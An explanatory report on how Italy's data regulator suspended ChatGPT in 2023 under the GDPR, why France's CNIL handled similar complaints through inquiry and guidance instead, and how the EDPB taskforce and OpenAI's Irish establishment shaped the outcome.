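# How France's data regulator handled the 2023 complaints about ChatGPT, compared with Italy's ban

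## Why could Italy stop ChatGPT in March 2023, and on what grounds did it do so?

The American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy until further notice. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy until 28 April. France's authority, the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), received complaints about ChatGPT that spring but did not block the service.

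Italy's data regulator is the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante). Like the French regulator, it enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data across the European Union since 2018.

### What the GDPR requires

Personal data means any information about an identifiable living person, such as an email address, a chat about someone's divorce, or a line about a local councillor in an old newspaper. Processing includes collecting, storing and using this information. The organisation that decides why and how to process the data, here OpenAI, has most of the legal duties.

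Under Article 6 of the GDPR, a company needs one of six legal bases for every use of personal data. Three matter for ChatGPT: the person has consented, the processing is necessary for a contract with that person (as when a company stores a customer's login), or the company has a legitimate interest that the person's own interests do not outweigh, in which case the person can object. OpenAI has a contract with people who open ChatGPT accounts, but it has none with people whose names appear on web pages in the training data, and it never asked for their consent. This second group may be very large. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that closed the Italian investigation, OpenAI told the regulator that over 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages.

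The GDPR also requires companies to explain how they use people's data, to keep the data accurate, and to answer requests for access, correction and erasure. After a leak, they have 72 hours to notify the regulator, unless the leak poses no real risk to anyone. They must also be able to prove that they follow these rules. Under this requirement, known as accountability, the burden of proving that there was a legal basis falls on the company, not the regulator.

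Anyone can lodge a complaint with a national data regulator, which then has to look into it and tell the complainant the outcome. A regulator can also open a case on its own initiative. The French case began with complaints, whereas the Garante opened the Italian one itself after reading press reports of a data leak.

Under Article 58, a regulator can then demand information, issue a warning or a reprimand, order a company to make its processing comply with the GDPR, restrict or ban the processing, and impose a fine. The fine can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for the most serious infringements. A regulator does not have to try the milder measures first. Italy's "ban" was a provisional limitation under Article 58(2)(f), an order to stop processing while the investigation continues.

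### Why each country could act alone

A large technology company in Europe usually answers to one main data regulator. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, the authority in the country where a company has its main or only EU establishment leads on cross-border processing, and the other national authorities work through it. For many American firms, that authority is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC).

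The one-stop-shop rule applies only if a company has an establishment in the EU, and OpenAI had none. It operated from California until 15 February 2024 (Chiara, 2025, *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*). The GDPR still applied to OpenAI because the law covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. But without a lead authority, each national authority was competent on its own territory, so the Garante could act for people in Italy and the CNIL for people in France without having to ask each other. OpenAI had appointed a representative in the European Economic Area, but a representative is only a point of contact and does not trigger the one-stop-shop.

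OpenAI seems to have behaved as if the rule already applied. On 23 March it reported that month's leak only to the DPC, while it was setting up an Irish subsidiary that was formally established a few days later. It later told the Garante that it had assumed in good faith that the DPC would pass the report on. The Garante rejected this because, without an EU establishment, OpenAI had to notify every authority whose residents the leak had affected, and it had not notified the Garante.

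### The leak of 20 March

The leak came from a bug in open-source software. OpenAI explained in *March 20 ChatGPT outage* that its servers kept user information in a cache and that many requests shared the same connections to it. If the system cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the answer stayed in the connection and the next request could receive it. This usually produced an error, but sometimes the stray data matched the expected type and one user saw another's information. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI made a server change that sharply raised the number of cancelled requests.

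Some users then saw the titles of strangers' conversations in their own sidebar, and possibly the first message of a stranger's new chat. The fault may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of paying ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window: name, email and payment address, card type, expiry date and the last four digits of the card number. OpenAI thought that other people had actually seen the data of extremely few users. It wrote to everyone the leak might have affected, including 440 people in Italy.

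### The order of 30 March

Ten days after the leak, the Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed order no. 112. The order, available in two machine translations in Diffchecker's *Provvedimento del 30 marzo 2023*, does not mention the leak that prompted the case. It refers only to media coverage of ChatGPT and a check the authority had carried out. It then gives four grounds, which *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) connects to Articles 5, 6, 8, 13 and 25 of the GDPR.

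The order's first ground was that OpenAI gave no information to users or to the other people whose data it had collected. This was not literally true, since OpenAI had a privacy policy, last updated on 14 March. In 2024 the Garante made a narrower and more convincing case. The policy was available only in English, and new users could not read it before entering their details. It covered only users' data, not the data OpenAI had gathered from the web about other people.

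The next ground was the lack of a legal basis for collecting personal data to train the algorithms. The regulator put most weight on this ground in its press release, which AGI's *Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* quotes. OpenAI later replied that a draft assessment of 24 February 2023 had named legitimate interests as its basis for training on users' chats. But ChatGPT had been public since November 2022, and the accountability rule requires a company to be able to show that it chose its legal basis before it started processing the data.

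Inaccuracy was the most novel ground. A language model produces likely text, which can be false when it describes a real person. Stanzione treated this as inaccurate processing of personal data, reasoning briefly that ChatGPT's answers do not always match the facts. If he was right, every chatbot built on a language model has this problem, and a better privacy notice would not fix it.

The remaining ground was the risk to children. OpenAI's terms limited the service to people aged 13 or over, but OpenAI did not check users' ages, so younger children could receive answers unsuited to their development. Stanzione cited the missing age check, together with the violations as a whole, as the reason for extending the order's limitation to the data of everyone in Italy.

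The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it. OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done and to answer the allegations, but ignoring the limitation in the meantime risked a fine and criminal penalties. The text does not support the Italian commentators who thought the company had 20 days before it had to comply and overreacted by leaving at once.

The order required OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It did not require the company to switch ChatGPT off there, but blocking Italian internet addresses was the obvious way to comply quickly. Visitors from Italy saw a notice, reproduced in ISACA's *AI Systems Training Pause Sought*, that OpenAI had "disabled ChatGPT for users in Italy at the request of the Italian Garante". The company also promised refunds to Italians who had bought a Plus subscription in March, according to LatestLY's *ChatGPT* (2023). The block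 kept new chats from Italy out of OpenAI's systems, but it could not affect text about people in Italy that OpenAI had already used for training, which the order, read literally, also covered.

### Was it urgent?

The order drew criticism within days, some of it from lawyers. The Garante is a board of four, and its president, Stanzione, had acted without the other three. He relied on an internal rule that lets the president decide alone when a matter is too urgent to wait for a meeting. Such a decision lapses unless the board ratifies it at its next meeting, within thirty days.

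On 2 April an Italian lawyer objected to the order on the Nexa mailing list, an internet policy forum hosted at the Polytechnic of Turin, in a message that Benedetto (2023) quoted in reply. He wrote that the regulator had claimed the matter was too urgent for its board even to meet, but had not explained the urgency in the order. He also doubted that anyone could comply in full, since OpenAI had no evident way to identify people living in Italy in a mass of training text.

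Other subscribers suggested reasons they thought the order had left out. Antonio (2023) thought the likely explanation was the leak, which the press release mentioned. Another argued that an emergency measure was justified because the system had been trained on millions of people's data without a legal basis and then produced falsehoods about them.

The complaint about the signature did not last long, because the board ratified the order in an extraordinary session on 8 April, nine days after Stanzione had signed it and well inside the limit. The complaint about reasons is harder to dismiss, because the next order mentions the ratification in a single clause and gives no argument for it. The closest thing to a defence is a remark in the Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023), a press release of 12 April, that the reasons for urgency would fall away once OpenAI had met the regulator's conditions.

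That remark does not fit well with the theory that the leak made the matter urgent. OpenAI had fixed the fault on the day it found it, and none of the conditions dealt with security. More plausibly, the matter was urgent because violations continued every day the service ran, with children signing up without age checks and people unaware that OpenAI was using their data. This is an inference, though, because the order did not give this reason, which would have taken only two sentences. The regulator also acted before it had asked OpenAI much. It did not request information on how ChatGPT worked, what OpenAI told people, how it kept out children and what had happened on 20 March until 4 April, five days after the order.

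Guido Scorza, one of the four board members, later spoke about the case in a personal capacity. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Scorza*, he accepted that stopping ChatGPT had been unpopular with Italian consumers. He said the authority tries to move as fast as it can on AI and that this sometimes means making mistakes, though he did not count the order among them.

### The conditions of 11 April

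OpenAI had 60 days to challenge the order in an Italian court, but it quickly sought to negotiate. It offered a meeting on 3 April, and its managers spoke to the Garante's board by video on 5 April. On 6 and 7 April it sent letters offering cooperation and asking the Garante to withdraw the limitation. AGI's *ChatGPT, il Garante inizia l'esame delle proposte di OpenAi* (2023) reported that the board began to study OpenAI's proposals on Saturday, 8 April. The board returned to them on 11 April.

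The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), order no. 114, set nine conditions. If OpenAI met the first seven by 30 April, the limitation would be suspended as soon as it did so. The board did not revoke the limitation, and it kept the right to step in again if the measures fell short. The right-hand column lists what OpenAI told the regulator it had done.

| Condition | Deadline | OpenAI's response |
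|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish a notice telling users and non-users how it uses their data for training, and what their rights are | 30 April | Published a privacy policy and help pages covering training |
| 2. Give people in Italy, users or not, a tool to object to the use of data obtained from third parties | 30 April | Opened a web form for objections and erasure requests |
| 3. Give them a tool to correct false output about themselves, or to have the data erased if correction is technically impossible | 30 April | Was still researching correction; took requests by email or through the same form |
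| 4. Show the notice before sign-up, and to existing users on their return | 30 April | Put links on the home, log-in and sign-up pages and in a window for returning users |
| 5. Stop citing contract as the basis for training on users' data; choose consent or legitimate interests | 30 April | Chose legitimate interests |
| 6. If it chose legitimate interests, let users object easily to training on their chats | 30 April | Offered an opt-out form |
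| 7. Add an age gate that screens out minors by the age they declare | 30 April | Asked new users for a date of birth, refused under-13s, and asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm a parent's consent |
| 8. Submit a plan for real age verification, to start by 30 September | 31 May | Sent a list of options on 31 May; chose an outside firm, Yoti, in September |
| 9. Run an information campaign in the main Italian media, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Placed an interview and notices in newspapers without that agreement |

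The fifth condition had the widest consequences. The board ruled out contract as a legal basis for training on users' data and let OpenAI choose between consent and legitimate interests, reserving the right to examine the choice afterwards. OpenAI chose legitimate interests, which allow a company to train on people's data until they object, whereas consent would have required it to ask each person beforehand.

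The regulator accepted less than its conditions required on two other points. Condition 7 required an age gate to keep out minors, and under the press release of 12 April users were to declare that they were over 18. OpenAI's gate let in users as young as 13 if they ticked the box for parental consent, though this matched condition 8, which allowed teenagers in with a parent's agreement. The larger gap was in correcting false statements about people. OpenAI could not reliably make the model replace a false statement with the true one, and in April 2023 it offered research and a contact form instead.

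### What changed, and for whom

OpenAI reported to the Garante on 28 April, two days early, and restored the service the same day. A spokesperson said the company had "addressed or clarified" the issues (Cyprus Mail, *ChatGPT is available again to users in Italy, spokesperson says*, 2023). The Garante welcomed the changes and said its investigation would continue.

The Italian regulator had asked for most of the tools "at least" for people connecting from Italy, but OpenAI offered several of them more widely. People across the EU could use the form for objecting to the use of their personal data in training. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* adds that all European users could use a form to keep their chats out of training. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) quotes the regulator as saying that OpenAI had made the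 extra information available to Europeans, whether or not they used ChatGPT, and in some cases to people outside Europe. People in France and Spain therefore gained rights in practice from the Italian order, although it had no force there.

ThePrint reported that the objection form required detailed personal information, including relevant prompts as evidence that ChatGPT was processing the person's data. Someone who had never used ChatGPT would have had to use it to get that evidence before they could object.

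Three days before ChatGPT returned to Italy, OpenAI's *New ways to manage your data in ChatGPT* introduced a setting that let users everywhere turn off chat history. OpenAI would not train on conversations held with history off, and would delete them after 30 days. It presented the setting as a simpler alternative to its existing opt-out process. The timing suggests that the Italian order hastened the change, but nothing in the announcement confirms that.

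OpenAI limited its age checks to Italy. It introduced an age gate for Italian sign-ups, along with a "welcome back" page for returning users. That autumn it also began using Yoti, again only in Italy, to estimate users' ages from a selfie or read them from an identity document. By then OpenAI was already in dispute with the Garante over the information campaign, and the investigation that began with the March leak was still open and would end in a €15 million fine.

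## What did the CNIL do with the complaints, and why did it not suspend ChatGPT?

On 5 April 2023, six days after the Italian order, the CNIL confirmed that it had received two complaints about ChatGPT. By 13 April it had five, and it announced a procedure to examine them. It did not suspend ChatGPT, although it had the legal power to do so.

### Who complained, and about what

Zoé Vilain of the campaign group Janus International sent the first complaint. She wrote that OpenAI did not ask her to agree to any terms of use or privacy policy when she tried to open an account, according to The Jakarta Post's *ChatGPT faces growing scrutiny in Europe* (2023). The GDPR does not require people to consent to a privacy policy, but her complaint bears on the duty to inform them (Article 13) and on the legal basis for processing their data (Article 6). OpenAI could hardly use a contract as its legal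 basis when it had never asked users to accept one.

The second complaint came from David Libeau, a developer, and concerned what ChatGPT wrote about him. He described the problem in a blog post, *ChatGPT will probably never comply with GDPR*. When he asked who had created a font called Hacked, ChatGPT correctly named him, but it produced a fake biography when he asked what else this person had done. He told the CNIL that it credited him with websites he had not created and online events he had not organised.

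In the post, Libeau listed four features that he thought the GDPR required of such systems:

- a list of sources with every answer, under the principles of lawfulness and accuracy in Article 5
- a way for the operator to find every occurrence of a name in the training data and the model, so that it can answer access requests under Article 15
- a way to edit or retrain the model without a person's data, for correction and erasure under Articles 16 and 17
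- safeguards that stop the system from producing a person's name or data, for objections under Article 21

He suspected that some of these were impossible. A commenter under the post agreed and concluded that the law should change. The commenter argued that a language model does not store facts about David Libeau anywhere an operator could look them up or delete them, because training spreads what the model learns across all its parameters. Someone, apparently Libeau, replied that people should be able to stop a company from using their data, whether the model had "stored" it or "learned" it. The CNIL would have to take a position on this dispute before deciding his complaint.

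Éric Bothorel, a member of the French parliament, complained that ChatGPT had got his date of birth and work history wrong (Asokan, 2023, *European Scrutiny of ChatGPT Grows as Probes Increase*). His complaint falls under the duty of accuracy in Article 5 of the GDPR and the right to correction in Article 16. An MP's date of birth and career are easy to look up, so this was a very clear test of the accuracy rule.

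None of the three publicly called for the CNIL to ban ChatGPT, as Italy had. Vilain told AFP that she was not against technology. Libeau wrote that ChatGPT should not be shut down, though he accepted an order to stop processing as a last resort. Bothorel told the broadcaster BFMTV that the issue was making OpenAI comply with the GDPR. According to Synthedia's *Breaking News*, neither of the first two complaints mentioned the March data leak. A regulator can still investigate issues that a complainant doesn't raise and use stronger measures than a complainant wants.

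### The procedure of 13 April

The CNIL called its step a "contrôle", or formal inspection. Its inspectors can visit a company, summon its managers, examine a website or app from their own office, or send written questions. The CNIL's president can then close the case, issue a formal notice to comply, or refer the company to the restricted committee, which imposes the CNIL's penalties.

The CNIL told Asokan's publication that the inquiry might take "a few weeks or several months". It was still under way on 5 June, when Félicien Vallet, an AI expert at the CNIL, gave a talk on generative AI. In his slides, *IA génératives* (2023), he noted that the complaints had come in since Italy acted, so the Italian order seems to have helped prompt the French case.

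### Could the CNIL have suspended ChatGPT?

The GDPR gives the CNIL the same power to restrict processing that the Garante used. Vallet's slides show that the CNIL knew the one-stop-shop rule did not apply.

French law also has a procedure for urgent cases. Under Article 21 of the Data Protection Act, the CNIL's president can refer a case to the restricted committee if a breach violates people's rights and she considers action urgent. The committee can then interrupt the processing for up to three months. In the most serious cases, the president can also ask a judge for an emergency order. The text of Article 21 is in *La loi informatique et liberté LIL4 et les décrets*, a collection compiled by AFCDP, an association of data protection officers.

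A French suspension would have been possible even with a lead authority in Ireland. Under the GDPR's *Article 66 Urgency procedure*, a national authority can bypass the usual cooperation rules in exceptional circumstances and adopt measures on its own territory for up to three months.

The French procedure is slower than the Italian one, which let the Garante's president act alone and hear OpenAI afterwards. The CNIL's president has to persuade a separate committee, and the company can respond before the committee decides. So an overnight suspension order was unlikely, but one within weeks was possible. By then the case for urgency might have been weaker, since OpenAI extended several of its Italian changes to the rest of the EU.

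The CNIL did not legally have to finish its inquiry before suspending ChatGPT, but it did have to find both a violation and a reason to act quickly.

### What the CNIL said at the time

The CNIL does not appear to have published a decision explaining why it did not suspend ChatGPT. This is not unusual, since a regulator that does not order a suspension has no order to justify. Any account of the CNIL's reasons therefore has to draw on statements it made for other purposes.

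The most important document is the CNIL's action plan of 16 May 2023, *Artificial intelligence* (2023). In it, the CNIL wrote that it had received several complaints against OpenAI and had opened a control procedure. It also wrote that the legal framework for training and using generative AI needed clarifying, that companies had told it they were unsure how the GDPR applied, and that a new European taskforce on ChatGPT was meant to produce a common analysis. The plan gives no reason for leaving ChatGPT available, but an authority that considers the rules unclear and is about to discuss them with its counterparts will find it hard to argue that a violation is clear enough for an emergency order.

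In his slides, Vallet asked whether ChatGPT breaches the GDPR when it produces something inaccurate about a person. He left the question open, which suggests that the CNIL had not yet settled it. Libeau and Bothorel had complained about this problem, and the Garante had already said it was a breach in its order of 30 March.

He then compared chatbots with search engines, which also collect text from across the web. Under the "right to be forgotten", a person in the EU can ask a search engine to stop showing certain results for their name, while the original web page stays up. A chatbot could similarly use a filter to block statements about the person without changing the model. Vallet thought the comparison was only partly valid, because a search engine builds an index, whereas people use language models for many different things. He marked these ideas as work in progress.

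Vallet gave the aim of the CNIL's work on generative AI as "permettre et encadrer" (to permit and provide a framework for) the development of systems that respect privacy. This general aim is the closest thing from that spring to a stated reason for leaving ChatGPT running, but Vallet did not offer it as one.

### Compliance before punishment

The following winter, when she was up for reappointment, the CNIL's president, Marie-Laure Denis, told members of parliament in written answers that the CNIL's general approach to enforcement was less about punishment than about getting organisations to comply, and that fines were only one way of doing this (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de Mme Marie-Laure Denis en vue de sa nomination*, 2024). She repeated the point in her foreword to the CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2023* (2024). The report's figures fit her description. In 2023 the CNIL handled over 16,000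 complaints, carried out 340 inspections, issued 168 formal notices and imposed 42 sanctions.

This policy does not explain the French decision very well, though people often cite it. Denis was writing at least nine months later, and mostly about fines. A provisional suspension stops the processing until the company complies, rather than punishing it for past conduct. The Italian order secured a list of changes within a month, so a regulator that puts compliance first could have chosen the same measure.

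The CNIL was not generally lenient towards large American companies either. Denis told the members of parliament that since 2019 it had imposed €594 million in fines, of which €510 million came from ten sanctions on major technology firms. She said it had no special policy for companies from outside Europe.

Elsewhere in her answers, she described an approach that fits the ChatGPT case better. She summed up the CNIL's strategy on advertising cookies and mobile apps as "consulter, clarifier, contrôler" (consult the industry, clarify the rules, then check whether companies follow them), and she wanted to extend it to other technologies. If the CNIL was already thinking this way in April 2023, suspending ChatGPT would have meant starting with the last step. This is an inference, but it accounts for both the lack of an order and the large amount of guidance that followed.

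### Did the government influence the decision?

France's digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, opposed a ban before the CNIL had opened its procedure. According to Techzine's *French Digital Minister*, he told the newspaper La Tribune in early April that he thought ChatGPT did not respect EU privacy law, but answered "non" when asked whether France should follow Italy. He argued that France should first master the technology, then regulate it so that it complied with society's principles. *ChatGPT scrutinised by data protection agencies* (Blocman, 2023) also reports his view that blocking ChatGPT was not the answer.

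The minister was saying that a service broke the law and should stay available, which is an odd position for a minister to take. He was more cautious at a business event on 17 April. According to the minutes in Wavestone's *Quelle politique nationale en matière de souveraineté numérique ?* (2023), he listed whether AI training was compatible with data protection among several questions that would need further legislation. He pointed out that the GDPR was older than generative AI. He also wanted France and Europe to have their own AI models, so that they would not depend on foreign powers and the French language and culture would be represented.

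The decision was the CNIL's to make, because it is an independent authority that takes no instructions from the government. There is no public evidence that Barrot tried to give it any. Barrot and the CNIL also disagreed on at least one point of law. Barrot described regulatory "sandboxes" as a way for companies to test products for a limited time without the usual rules. Denis later told parliament that French law does not allow the CNIL's own sandbox to suspend any legal requirement.

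The minister and the regulator may simply have shared a concern about French developers. The Garante's main argument, about the legal basis for training, applies to anyone who trains a language model on web text, including companies in France. In 2023 the CNIL was giving special support to Hugging Face, a company with French founders that hosts AI models and datasets and had led the development of the large language model BLOOM. Suspending ChatGPT on the Garante's grounds would have cast doubt on work the CNIL was helping to make lawful. No document shows that this affected the decision, but it is a more plausible influence than a minister's interview.

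### The action plan and the guidance

The CNIL had begun to organise its work on AI before anyone complained about ChatGPT, announcing a dedicated AI department in January 2023. Its digital innovation laboratory, LINC, published a set of articles on generative AI on 26 April, and the action plan followed three weeks later.

The plan had four parts: understanding how AI systems work and affect people, guiding the development of systems that respect privacy, supporting innovative companies, and auditing systems and protecting people. The fourth part covered the complaints against OpenAI, along with checks on "augmented" cameras and on the use of AI against fraud. The CNIL said it would look at whether AI companies had assessed the risks to people's data, told people about its use and planned for people's requests to exercise their rights.

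Most of what the CNIL published afterwards was guidance for developers. It put seven draft information sheets out for consultation in October 2023 and received 43 responses. It published the first final versions in June 2024, in *AI* (2024), and more in February 2025, in *AI and GDPR* (2025).

The CNIL considers that the GDPR gives developers a good deal of flexibility over training data. A company normally has to say exactly what it will use personal data for, but the developer of a general-purpose model can instead describe the type of system and its main functions. Developers can use very large datasets despite the rule against using more data than necessary, provided they select and clean the data. They can keep it for a long time if they can justify doing so and keep it secure. They can often reuse databases found online, as long as the data was not collected unlawfully and the new use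 is compatible with the original purpose.

In June 2025, the CNIL added guidance on legitimate interests, the legal basis OpenAI had chosen after the Italian order. It accepted that developers can often rely on this basis, even for text scraped from the web, if their interest is lawful, they need the data, and the effect on people is not disproportionate. The CNIL said developers who scrape should decide in advance what to collect, filter out what they do not need, and leave out sites that clearly object, for example through a robots.txt file, which tells automated programs which pages to avoid. Vallet had raised the robots.txt idea as an open question two years earlier.

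The CNIL partly agreed with Libeau on individual rights. It accepted that a large language model may contain personal data, in which case people keep their rights to access, correct and delete that data and to object to its use. But it accepted that cost, technical impossibility or practical difficulty can justify refusing a request. Where a company must comply, the CNIL may give it extra time.

Libeau would get much less from this than he asked for. He wanted the sources of every answer, but a developer that trains on many sources can usually publish a general notice with the categories of source or a few main examples. He wanted operators to be able to edit the model, but the CNIL allows them to refuse if they can show that this is impossible. The safeguards against false or unwanted output are the most promising part for him. The CNIL also encouraged developers to find ways to stop models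 disclosing confidential data, which is a different problem from inventing a biography.

### Does guidance help the people who complained?

One objection is that none of this gives a complainant a remedy. The sheets explain to developers how to build systems lawfully, but they do not establish whether OpenAI broke the law in 2023 or oblige it to correct anything. The rules on individual rights came out 22 months after Libeau and Bothorel complained, and may even help a company justify turning them down. Asking one authority to both advise and police AI companies also creates some tension.

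The CNIL has not answered this objection directly in the ChatGPT case. It came closest in Denis's foreword to the 2023 report, where she wrote that support prepares the future while sanctions reprimand the past. She considered both necessary, but thought that support should come first and that it only works if companies also fear sanctions. Under the action plan, the CNIL likewise investigates complaints while it clarifies the rules.

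This is a reasonable answer for the public. Clear rules on training data could protect millions of people who will never complain, and a company can hardly follow rules that the regulator has not worked out. It is a weaker answer for Bothorel, who complained that ChatGPT got his date of birth wrong. The duty to keep personal data accurate was in force before ChatGPT existed, and the CNIL could have ruled on whether that duty covers a chatbot's output without first settling how developers may collect text from the web. But suspending ChatGPT would not have corrected the error, because OpenAI still could not reliably make such corrections when the service returned to Italy.

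Under the GDPR, the complainants could also sue OpenAI directly, or take the CNIL to court if it did not tell them within three months how their complaint was progressing. Otherwise, a ruling on their cases depended on the procedure the CNIL had opened on 13 April.

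## What did the European taskforce settle, and where did the French complaints go?

On 13 April 2023, the day the CNIL opened its procedure, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) set up a taskforce on ChatGPT. The CNIL is a member of the EDPB, through which Europe's national data protection authorities coordinate their work. The taskforce published its first views on the law 13 months later. By then OpenAI had an establishment in Ireland, and the CNIL had probably lost the power to decide the French complaints on its own.

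### Why the EDPB set up a taskforce

After Italy acted alone, Germany's data protection commissioner said that Germany could follow, according to Reuters' *European privacy watchdog creates ChatGPT task force* (2023). Spain's authority announced its own investigation on 13 April. Since OpenAI had no lead authority, each regulator could have reached a different conclusion about ChatGPT.

According to the minutes of the EDPB's *78th Plenary meeting* (2023), the Italian authority told the other authorities what it had done, and they discussed how to enforce the GDPR consistently. They then launched the taskforce to exchange information and cooperate on possible enforcement against OpenAI. The taskforce could not decide a case or bind a national authority.

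The board has binding powers, and at the same meeting it used them to settle a dispute over whether the Irish regulator, the DPC, had to fine Meta for sending Facebook data to the United States, order it to comply, or both (EDPB, 2023). But such a dispute arises only when a lead authority circulates a draft decision and other authorities object. OpenAI had no lead authority, so there was no draft, and the board could do little more than provide a forum for discussion.

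The taskforce drew up a common list of questions, which several authorities sent to OpenAI. The questions covered the legal basis for processing, what OpenAI told people, security, how long it kept data, and people's rights, according to The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT*. On 16 January 2024, nine months after creating the taskforce, the board spelled out the group's mandate. Members were to share information about their dealings with OpenAI, coordinate their public statements, and quickly identify the issues that needed a common approach, according to the EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024). The board also asked for a public report on the interim results.

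The CNIL's role is poorly documented. It attended the April meeting, but the board kept the discussion of ChatGPT confidential. The minutes suggest that the taskforce did not include every EU authority, since the board's secretariat was to gather participants from those that were interested. William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, a law firm's commentary, says that every authority was a member. The CNIL very likely joined, since it had an open case and had mentioned the taskforce in its action plan, but what it argued in the taskforce is not public.

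In February 2025 the EDPB (2025) extended the taskforce's scope to AI enforcement in general. It also decided to set up a quick response team for urgent and sensitive matters, something it had lacked when Italy acted in March 2023.

### What the taskforce thought about training data and chats

In the report, dated 23 May 2024, the EDPB (2024) called its views preliminary and said they did not prejudge what each authority would conclude in its own investigation.

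The taskforce divided OpenAI's data processing into five stages: collecting training data, preparing and filtering it, training the model, handling users' prompts and ChatGPT's answers, and training on those prompts. Each stage needs a legal basis, and the stages affect different people. The first three may involve the data of someone who is named in a news article but has never used ChatGPT.

OpenAI relied on legitimate interests for scraping text from websites, so it had to weigh its own interest against those of the people concerned. The taskforce did not decide whether OpenAI had passed this test, but it suggested safeguards that would help. These included setting precise criteria for what to collect, leaving out certain types of data or sources such as public social media profiles, and deleting or anonymising personal data before training (quoted in 5 Essex Chambers, *First GDPR compliance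 report by the European ‘ChatGPT Taskforce’*, 2024).

The barristers at 5 Essex Chambers saw this as a way for AI companies to operate within the GDPR. That seems right, and it makes the taskforce's position milder than the Italian order of March 2023, which found no legal basis for training. The suggestion about anonymising can't apply to every name, though, because a chatbot trained on fully anonymised text could not give the name of France's president.

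The taskforce was stricter about sensitive data, such as information on health, sexual orientation or political opinions. A company can use such data if the person has "manifestly" made it public, but the taskforce did not think it was enough for the data to be available online. For example, a politician who campaigns for a party has made his political opinions public, but he has not made his health public if a neighbour writes about his illness on a forum.

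These views have since informed more formal guidelines on web scraping for generative AI, which the EDPB (2026) adopted in July 2026. The guidelines keep the balancing test and list similar safeguards, including excluding some sources by default and collecting only freely accessible data.

The taskforce wanted OpenAI to tell users clearly that it might train on their chats. It also considered it unfair to shift the risk onto users. If someone pastes a colleague's medical history into ChatGPT, for example, OpenAI cannot escape its own duties under the GDPR by writing in its terms that users are responsible for their inputs.

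### Why a warning about errors is not enough

Two of the French complainants, Bothorel and Libeau, were most concerned about accuracy. In June 2023, the CNIL's Félicien Vallet left open whether ChatGPT breaches the GDPR when it produces false information about a person. The taskforce later took a position on part of that question.

The taskforce thought OpenAI should explicitly warn users that the text may be "biased or made up", as quoted in Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*. Such a warning serves the duty of transparency, but a company must also meet the separate duty of accuracy under Article 5 of the GDPR. According to Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024), the taskforce found OpenAI's transparency measures useful for avoiding misunderstandings but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy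 principle".

The GDPR requires companies to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data, "having regard to the purposes" for which they process it. OpenAI could make a serious argument that a language model's purpose is to produce plausible text, so a false sentence is not like a false entry in a register. The taskforce partly agreed, noting that OpenAI processed the data to train ChatGPT, not necessarily to provide accurate information, and that this kind of training can lead to invented answers. But it also thought, as Verdict reported, that most users are likely to believe the answers. If they do, a false answer harms the person it describes about as much as a false register entry would.

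If ChatGPT gives the wrong date of birth for Bothorel, a notice that it can make mistakes is only a general caution. Readers cannot tell from it that this date is wrong, and the date remains attached to a real person. Similarly, a credit agency could not keep a false debt on someone's file by printing "may contain errors" on every report.

The taskforce did not say what would be enough to fix an error like the wrong date of birth ChatGPT gave for Bothorel. OpenAI could try to make the model give the right date, or block it from giving any. The taskforce noted that OpenAI suggested erasure when correction was not feasible, but this is an odd remedy for a member of parliament, whose date of birth is public and who presumably wants people to find the right one. The taskforce also set no acceptable error rate and did not rule that OpenAI had broken the law in any particular case.

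On people's rights more generally, the taskforce wrote that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance", as quoted by The Decoder. This is hard to reconcile with the CNIL's guidance of February 2025, which accepts technical impossibility as a possible reason for refusing a request. They may be compatible, because the taskforce was writing about the GDPR's requirements as a whole and the CNIL about individual requests. Still, Libeau would want to cite the taskforce's statement against OpenAI, which would want to rely on the CNIL's guidance in response.

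### How Ireland took over

OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, counted as its EU establishment from 15 February 2024. The one-stop-shop rule then applied to OpenAI, with the DPC as its lead authority. CPO Magazine's *OpenAI Shifts EU Data Privacy Responsibility to Dublin Office* reports that OpenAI changed its European terms and emailed some users about it. The article attributes Dublin's popularity with technology companies to low taxes and the DPC's reputation for leniency.

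The GDPR does not specify what happens to cases that are already open when a company sets up in the EU. In April 2019, four years before the ChatGPT complaints, the French and Swedish authorities asked the EDPB when an authority's power over a case becomes fixed. They listed several possible moments, from the arrival of a complaint to the final decision.

The EDPB replied in its *Opinion 8/2019 on the competence of a supervisory authority* (2019) that competence can change until the final decision. Until then, a company that creates a main establishment in Europe can benefit from the one-stop-shop, and every pending case passes to the authority of the country where it has settled. If the board had fixed competence when the complaint arrived, the CNIL would have kept the ChatGPT file.

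The board had practical reasons. An authority can enforce its decision more easily against a company on its own territory. The date of a final decision is also easy to establish, which reduces the risk that two authorities both think they are in charge, or that none does. The drawback is that a company under investigation can take its case away from a regulator by moving. To guard against this, the board said that the establishment has to be real and lasting, that the company has to prove this, and that regulators should check.

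On 13 February 2024, two days before OpenAI's change took effect, the EDPB issued another opinion at France's request. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued EDPB Opinion on the Notion of "Main Establishment of a Controller"*, a company's central office in the EU counts as its main establishment only if that office decides why and how the company processes personal data and can have those decisions carried out. This test is awkward for a company that runs its research from California. But the opinion was not about OpenAI, and the one-stop-shop also covers a company with a single establishment in the EU.

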